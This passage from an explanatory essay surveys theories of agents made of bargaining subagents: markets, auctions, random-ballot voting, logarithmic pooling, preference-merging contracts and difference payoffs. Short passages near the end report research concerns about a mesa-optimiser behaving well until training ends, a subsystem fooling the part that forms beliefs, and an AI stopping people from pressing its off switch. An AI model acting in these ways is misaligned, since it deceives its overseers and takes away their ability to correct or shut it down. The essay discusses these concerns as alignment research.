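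He raised objections to all three. When he wrote, researchers were still arguing about whether whole AI systems understood their situation, so it was a further leap to assume that their parts did. Ngo finds this plausible for a part as large as a worldview, but less so for smaller ones. He relies on the human case, where it is hard to describe inner conflict without granting the parts some cunning. For example, writing a daily schedule might help someone get more work done until, after a few weeks, even writing the schedule becomes unpleasant. A part that dreads work seems to have spotted the trick and blocked it, but simple association would have the same effect, because the person has learned that hours of unpleasant work follow the schedule.

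The second assumption fails if an AI has no say in its own development. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network to improve its score on the training task without its consent. Ngo replied that in the long run AIs could influence training by choosing or creating their own data, steering what they explore or how they think, or persuading people to change the procedure. These methods all work through the AI's behaviour, so they favour whichever parts already control it. A goal that rarely affects behaviour would have little bargaining power.

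### What makes an internal bargain hold

Two goals inside one agent have no court to enforce their agreements, unlike two companies with a contract. Learning makes this problem worse, because a later version of the agent may discover that an earlier one made a foolish promise that would take a lot to keep. The earlier version may also have been too simple to predict whether its successor would keep the promise. Ngo tentatively appeals to symmetry, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

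A made-up example shows when this could work. Suppose each version of an agent loses 1 point by keeping its predecessor's promise, and gains 3 points if its successor keeps the promise it makes in turn. If every version keeps its predecessor's promise only when that predecessor did the same, a version that breaks the promise saves 1 point but misses out on 3, so each does best to keep its word, even without an outside enforcer. But if every version expects its successor to break the promise whatever it does, keeping its predecessor's promise loses it 1 point and gains it nothing, so they all break their promises.

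Both patterns sustain themselves once they exist. Ngo hopes that keeping commitments is a Schelling point (an option that agents converge on because it stands out), but he does not claim to have shown this. Even the trusting pattern collapses if keeping a promise means giving up more than 3 points, or if some version knows it will be the last.

Ngo took encouragement from updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it knows now. He summarised its main prescription as "respect your past selves". He also expects old promises to become easier to keep as agents become more intelligent and gain resources. That is plausible for modest promises, but it does not help if a past goal and a present one would each require all of the agent's resources.

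### A market for beliefs

In March 2025 Ngo proposed a way to run a coalition that was meant to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by reporting and acting honestly. The standard way to combine several utility maximisers is to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Harsanyi's theorem supports this method, but the method gives each part a reason to lie about what it wants.

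One of his examples of a better procedure is the rule that one party divides something and the other chooses a share. The rule protects both parties, but it isn't strictly incentive-compatible, because the divider can gain by exploiting what it knows about the chooser's preferences. Suppose one part of a person wants to read and values every free hour equally, while another wants to run and cares only about daylight hours. They have 16 hours to divide, eight of them in daylight. If the reading part knows what the running part wants, it can offer a choice between five daylight hours and the remaining 11 hours. The running part takes the five, which are more than half of the hours it cares about. The reading part gets 11 hours instead of the eight it would have got from an even split.

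Ngo proposed a prediction market for disagreements about facts. It is meant to stop parts from misreporting their beliefs to shift the result, which they can have reason to do when their estimates are averaged. Suppose a part thinks the chance of rain is 60% and expects another part with equal weight to report 20%. If it reports honestly, the average will be 40%. If it claims to be certain of rain, the average will be 60%, which it believes is right.

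In a market, the parts would trade shares that pay one credit if it rains. At a price of 0.40, a part that thinks rain is 60% likely expects to gain 0.20 credits per share, so it buys, which pushes up the price. Parts that are often wrong lose credits and influence. Parts with special knowledge can profit in their own field, and any part that notices a contradiction between two prices can profit from trades that remove it.

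Andrew Critch's work on negotiation gives the idea some support, because it implies that parts with different predictions should bet their influence on those predictions. Suppose one part puts the chance of rain at 80% and another puts it at 20%. They could agree that the first gets 80% of the influence if it rains and the second gets 80% if it stays dry. Each expects to get 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the influence, so both prefer the bet to an even split.

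A market is less reliable when traders care how the agent acts on its prices. A part that would gain the equivalent of 20 credits from staying indoors may accept a five-credit loss to push up the price of a bet on rain. The threat of losing credits deters only parts that expect to need them later.

### An auction for control

A market can't easily settle what to do, because a part that wants a complex plan to happen needs control over every piece at once, whereas a part that expects the plan to happen can profit by predicting any piece of it. Ngo therefore suggested auctioning control. The winner pays its bid, carries out its plan and collects the reward. The auction is meant to stop parts from exaggerating the value of their plans, which would help them win control if the agent chose the plan with the highest promised value.

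The auction comes from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). In its version, each bidder promises a reward and bids that amount or all its credits, whichever is less. Suppose subagents A and B start with 10 credits each. A promises a reward of 7 for a plan that yields 4, and B promises 5 for a plan that yields 6.

| Round | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Reward | A's credits afterwards | B's credits afterwards |
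|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | A | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | A | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | B | 6 | 4 | 12 |

A loses 3 credits each time it wins, and after two rounds it can no longer outbid B, which then gains 1 credit a round. But a part that overclaims does not always lose control. If A promised 9 for a plan that paid 6, its credits would fall from 10 to 7 and then to 6. It would then bid 6, receive 6 and keep winning, so the auction would have corrected A's claim but left A in control.

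Oesterheld and colleagues also give every bidder a small allowance, so the agent never permanently rules one out. Suppose A receives a third of a credit in round 3, a quarter in round 4 and so on. By round 8 it has just over 5 credits. It outbids B once, earns only 4 and drops back below B. It wins again in rounds 21, 57 and 155, with each wait about 2.7 times as long as the one before. A always gets another chance, in case its plan has improved, but the average loss per round from these tests shrinks towards zero.

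The auction is a way to build what they call a boundedly rational inductive agent, their standard for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know. Suppose an agent can take either 0.6 credits or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the usual theory of choice, the agent should just compute the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. An agent that can't predict such digits should take the 0.6 credits.

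Their standard has two conditions. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a bidder keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing that bidder, and can go on rejecting it only if the bidder's total shortfall against its promises in those tests grows without limit. An agent that meets both conditions learns to earn, on average, at least as much as any guaranteed payoff it can easily identify.

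Such an agent also copes with a kind of self-reference that a perfect reasoner can't handle. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A reasoner that could predict its own choice would always want to switch. A learner gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, so it settles on the first. Tivy's appeal to the paradoxes of self-reference therefore doesn't rule out sensible choice by an agent made of fallible bidders.

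But the theory gives less support to the idea of self-interested parts. Its bidders are programs that issue recommendations and promises, and the proofs hold whether or not they want credits, so Minsky's mindless processes could take part. Bidders that did want credits might behave differently. For example, once A is down to 4 credits, B could bid 4.01 and keep nearly 2 credits a round. In a single round, B would lose this incentive to underbid if the winner paid only the second-highest bid, a format that Oesterheld and colleagues mention as an alternative. Their theory also covers only agents that seek the best reward in the current round, whereas bargains are often about the future.

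The auction also needs an auctioneer, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove must have at least slightly more computing power than any bidder. Otherwise a bidder could simulate the agent and promise the maximum reward for an option the agent was about to reject, so its promise would never be tested. Tivy's dictator must also stay ahead of his subordinates, but in the auction a small lead is enough.

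### A vote on values

The auction needs an agreed measure of reward, which parts with different values may not have. A market can't supply one, because no later observation reveals which values were correct. Ngo turned to random-ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for an imagined parliament of moral views. The agent draws one ballot at random and takes that voter's favourite option, so a part with 30% of the votes gets its way 30% of the time. This is meant to prevent a majority from excluding everyone else, and to remove any reason to vote for an option other than one's favourite, unless the parts make a deal.

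Ngo wants the parts to make deals, because repeated compromises could build small coalitions into larger ones. Suppose two parts have half the votes each, and one wants X while the other wants Y. Each values its favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise, Z, at 7. Both do better by voting for Z, which gives each of them 7, than by voting for their favourites, which gives each an expected value of 5 because X and Y are equally likely to win.

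But if one part votes for Z as promised and the other votes for its favourite, the defector can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, and its partner only 3.5. The two parts are in a prisoner's dilemma, so the vote produces good compromises only if something else enforces the bargain. Another weakness, which Ngo pointed out, is that parts have a reason to start with extreme positions to win larger concessions.

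Kulveit objected to theories in which agents combine into a contract, because a decision procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own. To solve this, Ngo treats the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the outcome of the vote as its goals. He conjectured, but has not proved, that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often arrive at something like this arrangement. In 2024 he called the coalitional frame "speculative and vague", and in 2025 he still described the work as tentative.

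### Organisational rot

The economist Robin Hanson has written about organisational rot, in which the boundaries between an organisation's parts break down and it becomes increasingly dysfunctional. Ngo admitted in *Coalitional agency* that letting many subagents weigh in on each decision makes a coalition prone to rot. If ten parts each have a veto and each independently approves 95% of good plans, only about 60% of those plans (0.95^10) are approved by all ten, compared with about 86% if there are three parts.

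As remedies, Ngo suggested setting clear boundaries around what each part decides, or reorganising the parts from time to time. Parts may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above, so he hoped that they could resolve inconsistencies locally. One commenter blamed rot on the parts' efforts to get round the boundaries, and suggested that giving them a say might lead to better compromises. An agent could set boundaries and still give its parts a say by consulting them widely about where the boundaries should lie, but not about everyday decisions within them. The auction already does some of this by giving one part control over a whole plan.

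### Whether one agent could simply listen

Another commenter objected that an agent doesn't need to be built from subagents to get the benefits of a coalition. An ordinary agent could choose which other agents to listen to, including imaginary ones, and act as their coalition would want. To do this seriously, it would have to commit to using their answer before knowing it.

The strength of this objection depends on whether the agent can stop listening. A restaurant owner who asks her waiters for advice can ignore them when they recommend higher wages. If she gives them votes that she can't take back, they share control even though she chose the arrangement. An agent that can drop its advisers at any time is unitary, and its advisers have no bargaining power, but if it has bound itself to follow them, it behaves like a coalition, however it began. So the objection shows that a coalition need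 not grow from the bottom up, but it doesn't show that listening would protect the parts' interests if the agent could stop at any time.

### A mathematical theory of composite agents

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) is the fullest formal development since Ngo's 2025 proposal. Lee, Kondor and Ngo represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The idea comes from active inference, a theory with roots in neuroscience. In this theory, an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and then acts to make its predictions come true. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They also represent a group of agents as a probability distribution, so parts and wholes are the same type of object, as Kulveit demanded.

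The simplest way to combine agents is to take a weighted average of their probabilities, which Lee and colleagues call linear pooling. Their main alternative is logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the probabilities together after raising each one to a power:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the members' distributions, the weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1.

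Suppose two parts of a person are planning an evening. Both give a 90% probability to dinner with friends. The first gives 9% to reading and 1% to running, and the second swaps those two figures. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling raises dinner to 93.75% and gives reading and running 3.125% each. Averaging leaves dinner at 90% and gives the other two 5% each. In natural logarithms, each part's expected utility is about −0.36 when it acts alone, −0.32 under logarithmic pooling and −0.45 under averaging.

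In this example both parts gain from logarithmic pooling and lose from averaging. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging never helps one member without hurting another. They note that averaging amounts to picking a member at random as dictator, which is close to random-ballot voting. Their result is therefore a problem for Ngo's voting proposal, unless the voters agree on a compromise before the draw.

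Logarithmic pooling has limits too. If there are only two possible outcomes, two agents with different distributions can never both gain. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain in some groups, but in others no choice of weights makes this possible. Even when every member gains from joining a group, some of a member's own parts may not. For example, a woman might benefit from joining a hard-working team while the part of her that wants sleep loses out.

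The gains also arise only because the theory assumes, oddly, that a part acting alone will sometimes follow its weaker inclinations. In the example, each part could do even better alone by always choosing dinner, which would give it an expected utility of about −0.11.

Lee and colleagues also apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out the opposite character. They prove that if training gives much more weight to a helpful component but barely changes the model's overall behaviour, either an opposing component must gain weight or other friendly components must lose it. The result doesn't apply to training that substantially changes the overall behaviour.

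The theory can also split any agent into any number of distinct subagents, which makes it as permissive as the construction by Gerber and colleagues, which can describe any group as a single agent. Lee and colleagues accept that the subagents in their mathematics need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network. Their model covers only one step of behaviour at a time and takes the weights as fixed, so it does not explain how the parts would bargain over those weights or what would stop them from breaking a deal.

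## The view that optimisation turns parts into components of one agent

On the convergence view, bargaining among an agent's parts is temporary, because whatever improves the whole agent, whether evolution, training or a designer, also removes the parts' independence until they work like components of a machine. Cole Wyeth argued for this in a reply to remarks Ngo made at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Wyeth understood Ngo to be claiming that every agent consists of cooperating subagents, that agents need subagents for hard problems, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency.

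AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computing power, but theorists use it as a standard for judging real agents.

### Agents without subagents

If every agent consists of smaller agents, the smaller ones must have subagents too, and so on without end. Ngo answers that the hierarchy stops at parts whose tasks are too simple to require new concepts. A part that picks up a cup, for example, might plan only one second ahead and score 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over.

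Wyeth pointed out that some useful agents have no subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and replies, assumes its opponent will always find the best reply, and scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula. The formula supplies the goal, the search does the planning, and no part of the program pursues a different goal.

MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI, can also learn. It predicts its surroundings by averaging over many simple models, plans by sampling possible futures, and takes its goal from a separate reward signal. It learned a wide variety of games from scratch with very little tuning. Its models compete in the sense that better predictors get more weight, but none has a stake in what the program does, so they are more like Simon's gears than bargaining parts.

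Wyeth conceded that the stronger game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero fit his view less well. They plan using a model of the game and an evaluation of positions, but the networks that provide these probably duplicate a lot of work, and the networks that suggest promising moves make it harder to separate beliefs from goals.

These programs are counterexamples to the claim that all agents have subagents. They are weaker evidence about hard problems, because the rules of a game stay the same, whereas Ngo was mainly interested in agents that have to form new concepts.

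### The man o' war

Wyeth accepted that agents can usefully contain subagents. But the coalition view predicts something only if the subagents are large enough for their negotiations to change what the whole agent does. If a brain's neurons had tiny goals of their own but together carried out a single plan, the brain would still be a conventional agent.

Wyeth's best example was the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. They specialise in tasks such as floating, stinging, digestion and reproduction, and cannot survive alone. The colony sails about and catches prey like a single animal, so a casual observer takes it for one. Wyeth thinks that members of such a tight coalition naturally become components of a larger system, and that close cooperation among equals is not stable in biology.

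He also denied that the cells of larger animals show the benefits of coalitions. Doubling a cell's width multiplies its surface area by four and its volume by eight, so each unit of volume has half as much surface for taking in food and releasing waste. Large animals therefore need many cells, whether or not this helps them make decisions. Computers do not face this limit, and their transistors are not agents.

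The man o' war shows that separate organisms can become components, but not that optimisation always has this effect. Its members can't leave, so they have little to bargain with. This makes it a better comparison for a mind, whose parts can't leave either, than for a firm, whose employees can.

### Choosing a leader

Wyeth suggested that a true coalition might use Nash bargaining, which picks the option with the highest product of the parties' gains. Suppose one part of an agent values X at 10 and Y at 0, and the other part values X at 0 and Y at 10. The product is 0 for either option, but a coin flip between them gives each part an expected gain of 5, so its product is 25. The coalition therefore prefers the coin flip to both of its possible results. An expected utility maximiser can't do this, because it values a gamble at the average of what the outcomes are worth to it, weighted by their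 probabilities.

He suspected that such a coalition would be unstable, because its parts could pick a leader at random and obey it. Ngo replied that this arrangement is very far from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. As in the random-ballot vote, both parts would do better with a compromise, Z, that each values at 7. Ngo added that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to lose out to those that don't. One commenter expected this pattern to change once AI could do most work and rulers no longer depended on their people.

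However, the parts could agree to obey a leader that maximises the sum of their utilities, rather than choose a dictator. Such a leader would choose Z, which is worth 14 in total, over X or Y, which are each worth 10. So Ngo's objection defeats random dictatorship, but the parts might still merge on better terms.

### Whether the models agree only at the limit

Ngo's main reply was that coalitions and agents like AIXI converge only as planning becomes nearly perfect. The chess program Stockfish will play a move that violates every rule of thumb, because it has calculated far enough ahead for its evaluation of the move to be reliable. An agent that could plan this precisely in the real world would not need a part that distrusts clever plans. Ngo places that level of planning well beyond what he would call superintelligence, and thinks the coalition model will describe agents better until then.

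Wyeth asked whether the coalition view was only about structure, with coalitions as a way to approximate an agent with separate beliefs and goals. He would have found that plausible. Ngo said his claim was stronger. He thought nobody yet knows what it means to approximate such an agent under realistic conditions, because the agents in the standard theory can't learn new concepts.

Wyeth later partly changed his mind, writing that he was "increasingly convinced" that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence. A Bayesian agent divides its belief among a set of hypotheses and updates as evidence arrives, and the usual guarantees require the set to contain the truth. Wyeth came to doubt that an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand ever has such a set. He now sees advantages in methods that combine experts who each understand only part of a problem, although he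 still favours the Bayesian approach when the truth could be among the hypotheses.

He remained unconvinced that coalitional agency was the right direction. His change of mind weakens the case for treating AIXI as the standard for all agents, but it doesn't show that agents need parts with separate interests, because an agent can consult many partial experts and still have one goal.

### What a committee with vetoes loses

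John Wentworth also changed his mind, but towards the convergence view. In 2019 he argued in *Why Subagents?* that a committee whose members all have vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences don't go in circles. He suggested that such a committee describes markets and human minds better than a single utility function does.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023) illustrates the case for markets with two traders, Alice, who cares more about peppers, and Bob, who cares more about mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log p + ½ log m and Bob's is ½ log p + log m. If a mushroom trades for three peppers, Alice will hold six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob one and a half. (The dialogue swaps these ratios by mistake, so the figures here differ from the original.)

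Now an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, accepting raises her utility from 7.23 to 7.26, using logarithms to base 10. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, accepting lowers his from 6.54 to 6.48. Whether the market accepts the trade therefore depends on who owns the goods, even at the same prices.

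Nate Soares replied that a market can have preferences about who owns what. He also argued that intelligent traders would not let vetoes stand in the way of a certain gain. A made-up example shows the problem. Take a person with one part that cares about pay and another that cares about holidays:

| | Pay part | Holiday part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade X: a promotion with weekend work | +3 | −1 | +2 |
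| Trade Y: a sabbatical on reduced pay | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Both trades | +2 | +2 | +4 |

The holiday part vetoes the promotion and the pay part vetoes the sabbatical, so the person gets neither. If the parts commit in advance to accepting both, each gains 2. If they agree to accept every trade with a positive total, the person acts on one utility function, which is the sum of the parts' utility functions.

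Only one of the trades has to happen. In one of Soares's examples, a coin flip decides whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

### The pizza contract

Soares persuaded Wentworth, who developed the argument with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). In their example, John and David share a pizza and must both agree to any swap. John rates anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3, with higher numbers better. David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy, because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

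They could each promise to drop one veto, but David would lose out if pepperoni offers were much more common than anchovy offers. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let chance decide whether each promise applies. For example, suppose John and David start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. They then get a single offer, which is anchovy 20% of the time, pepperoni 60% of the time, and otherwise something they both refuse.

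| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both promises always apply | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| David's promise applies one time in three | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The last arrangement leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and moves ten percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, so both of them gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar improvement is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third option against either. Once no such trio remains, the options can be sorted into ranked groups, and the ranks serve as a utility function. They describe the argument as intuitive but not fully rigorous.

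### What the agreement requires

Such an agreement needs enforcement. Once the promotion has gone through, the pay part has its 3 points and would lose 1 by allowing the sabbatical. If it can still veto the sabbatical, it will, and a holiday part that foresees this will block the promotion.

The parts also need to know each other's payoffs. If the pay part claims it would lose 4 points from the sabbatical, when it would really lose 1, the total appears to be −1 and they reject the sabbatical. The pay part keeps its 3 points, and the holiday part is left with −1.

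The holiday part must also have good reason to expect the sabbatical. If the chance that it follows the promotion is q, the holiday part expects 3q − 1 from the deal, so it benefits only if q is more than a third. The parts may disagree about q. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that differing beliefs could make the agreement unattractive, but suggest that bets or insurance might solve this. The pay part could compensate the holiday part if the sabbatical never came. But if the parts have a means of compensation, the pay part could compensate the holiday part for the promotion at once, and neither would have to trust the other about the sabbatical.

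Finally, the parts must agree on how to compare their utilities. A trade worth +1 to the pay part and −2 to the holiday part has a total of −1. If we measure the pay part's utility in units a third as large, the same trade is worth +3 and −2, for a total of +1. We cannot tell from either part's choices which units are right. Soares accepts this, and says that the parts also need a shared idea of what is fair. The argument for merging therefore does not determine the weights, even though a weighted sum can describe a merged agent.

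Wentworth and Lorell note that if contracts like these are possible in real markets, someone could earn money by arranging them. Most economists deny that a single utility function describes most markets, which suggests either that someone is missing an opportunity or that the obstacles are large. Soares would expect much more intelligent agents to overcome such obstacles. He agreed that many existing systems pass up certain gains, but thought this mattered little for AI alignment.

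### Whether gaps in preferences must close

Many AI safety researchers have made the broader claim that, according to coherence theorems, a capable agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that no theorem shows this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility maximisation exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but their theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

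A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title unfair, since the same reasoning could be used to deny that voting has impossibility theorems, whose assumptions also might not hold. Thornley replied that he was using the definition earlier writers had given. Two years earlier, Grace (2021) had defended a more modest claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that these arguments show a pressure on agents rather than a strict requirement.

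Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that persists when one is slightly improved. His example is someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with a dollar.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead it to give up an option and end up with a worse one. Suppose a worker has a gap between job A, with low pay and long holidays, and job B, with high pay and short holidays. She might move from A to B and then to A−, which is job A with slightly lower pay. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. This keeps her in B without requiring her to act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

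In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, he extended this to missed gains. Suppose moving from job A to job B would later let a worker move to A+, which is job A with slightly higher pay. A committee with vetoes would block both moves. A worker who plans ahead moves to B, and can then stay there or move to A+ without ending up worse off than in A.

Wentworth replied that agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answered that the worker can treat the move to B as a gamble that might lead to A+, and may have a gap between this gamble and staying in A. Another commenter thought that staying would be a mistake, because moving sometimes gets her a better version of A and otherwise gets her a job that she can't rank below A. Thornley pointed out that the general principle behind this objection leads to circular preferences. Three lottery tickets show how, with the roll of a die deciding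 which job she gets:

| Ticket | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A+ | B | A |
| Green | A | A+ | B |
| Blue | B | A | A+ |

Red gives a better result than green on a roll of 1 or 2, and she can't rank their results on the other rolls, so the principle requires her to prefer red to green. For the same reason, it requires her to prefer green to blue and blue to red, even though all three tickets give her the same chances of the same jobs.

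Thornley accepted that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent by filling in its gaps. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or gradient descent might be this designer, which would support the convergence view because the parts would not have to negotiate. But the designer needs to know which opportunities are more common. If choosing B leads to A+ in half the cases, and choosing A leads to a better version of B in the other half, an agent that always chooses the same job misses the improvement as often as one that chooses at random.

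*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated strategies, even under uncertainty, by comparing whole plans and using its earlier options to break ties. Wentworth objected that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Thornley had hoped to use these gaps to build an AI that would not resist being switched off. Wentworth worried that if the AI happened to pick a plan in which nobody pressed the off switch, it would stop anyone from pressing the switch.

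Sami Petersen's paper compares the agent to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Gaps in an agent's preferences are also not evidence of a coalition, since the mule can be undecided without containing parts that bargain. Even if Thornley and Petersen are right that capable agents can keep these gaps, they have not shown that such agents have subagents.

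An agent with a single utility function can still value more than one thing. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's actions as well as the resources it ends up with. For example, a trading program could value both profit and honest dealing and still be a unitary agent.

### Unity as a design problem

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, writing for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also want agents to be unified, but they think a designer has to secure that unity. They call this problem subsystem alignment. In their deliberately crude example, one subsystem forms an agent's beliefs and another acts, using those beliefs to judge its own success. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the one that forms beliefs.

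They conclude that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own parts unless there is strong reason to think it always can. The same caution applies to any coalition that needs a referee. The auction for control, for example, works only if the auctioneer has more computing power than the bidders.

Dividing up a task is also difficult. An agent that builds houses shouldn't create a subagent that cares only about stairs, because the stairs have to suit the house. But if the subagent takes on the whole goal, the agent has put a second house-builder inside itself without simplifying anything. If the subagent takes on less than the whole goal, it may find it easier to convince the agent that the stairs are good than to build good stairs.

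Demski and Garrabrant think that designers might manage this for parts that they specify themselves. But designers eventually have to rely on trial and error, as in machine learning, which searches a huge range of possible programs for one that performs well. The search may find a program that pursues a goal of its own, which researchers call a mesa-optimiser. Its goal needs to agree with the designer's only in the cases that the search checks. A designer who wants pizza, for example, might get a program whose goal is to knead dough. This happened in evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction but produced organisms that want many other things. So optimisation can create parts with their own goals as well as turn existing parts into components of one agent.

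A mesa-optimiser might recognise that it is in training and behave well until training ends. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple example to show how hard this is to rule out by testing. A program must print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before printing a 0. To be certain about an arbitrary program just by watching it, we would have to wait as long as the longest such delay among programs of the same length, and that delay grows with program length faster than any computable function. The problem would be easy for anyone who could read the program's code, but machine learning often produces programs that are very hard to read.

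## The view that local incentives can be made to serve the whole

On the aligned-incentives view, much larger systems can work like a restaurant that gives its waiter a share of the profit. As long as each part gains only when the whole does better, the parts don't have to merge or bargain.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center developed a mathematical version of this idea in the late 1990s. They had in mind systems such as data networks and groups of satellites, where no central controller can direct every component. They proposed putting a learning program in charge of each component and giving each program its own payoff to maximise. In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked which payoffs would lead the programs to produce the result the designer wants, the reverse of the usual problem of predicting what self-interested parts will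 do.

### Why sharing out the total can fail

If world utility is divided among the parts so that their payoffs add up to the total, a part can still raise its own payoff by lowering everyone else's. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example with six drivers travelling between two towns. Each of the two routes has a narrow road, where each driver's delay is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide road, where the delay is 50 plus the number of drivers. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. If three drivers take each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

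Now someone builds a link that lets a driver use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The cost of using the link is 10 plus the number of drivers on it. The first driver to use it has a total cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But she adds 10 to the cost of each of the three drivers already on the second narrow road, and takes 1 off the cost of each of the two still on the wide road. The total cost for all drivers rises by 26. Once two drivers use each of the three possible routes, everyone has a cost of 92 and nobody can reduce it by switching. The new road has made every driver worse off, a result known as Braess' paradox.

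### Alignment and a clear signal

Wolpert and Tumer therefore required payoffs to be aligned with world utility, a property they call "factored". This means that when one part changes its behaviour while the others don't, its payoff rises if and only if world utility rises. The drivers' costs fail this test, because a change that lowered one driver's cost by 2 raised the group's by 26.

The simplest aligned scheme sets every part's payoff equal to world utility, but this makes it hard for each part to learn what its own actions contribute. Wolpert and Tumer measure this by a payoff's learnability, roughly its sensitivity to the part's own actions divided by its sensitivity to everyone else's. Tumer and Wolpert use this in *A Survey of Collectives* to explain why stock options usually work better in small companies than in large ones. A waiter in a restaurant with four staff may notice that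 giving away desserts reduces his profit share, but in a chain with 4,000 staff, almost all the changes in his share have other causes.

This gives a designer a reason to use local payoffs even for programs that have no careers, which is part of what Tivy's argument lacked. However, a local payoff can still be aligned with the goals of the whole.

### The difference payoff

Wolpert and Tumer's main proposal is to pay each part the difference it makes. Let G be world utility, and suppose the designer picks a default action for each part, such as doing nothing. The payoff of part i is:

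D_i = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with i's replaced by the default)

The "wonderful life utility" is named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

To see why this payoff is aligned, suppose that part i switches from action a to action b while the others carry on as before. The second term of D_i contains the default instead of i's real action, so it is the same before and after the switch. It cancels out when we subtract the old payoff from the new one:

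change in D_i = G(b, others' actions) − G(a, others' actions) = change in G

The argument holds for any world utility and any default. Subtracting the second term also removes much of the variation that other parts cause, so the payoff is easier to learn from.

For example, suppose eight agents can each decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, and that n users get a total yield of n(10 − n). An agent that stays out gets nothing. If staying out is the default, each user's difference payoff is n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n), which simplifies to 11 − 2n.

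| Users | Total yield | Equal share | Difference payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | −3 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | −5 |

If the users share the yield equally, even the eighth gets 2 by joining, so all eight join and the total is 16. If each user gets its difference payoff, the fifth gains 1 by joining but a sixth would lose 1, so only five join and the total reaches its maximum of 25.

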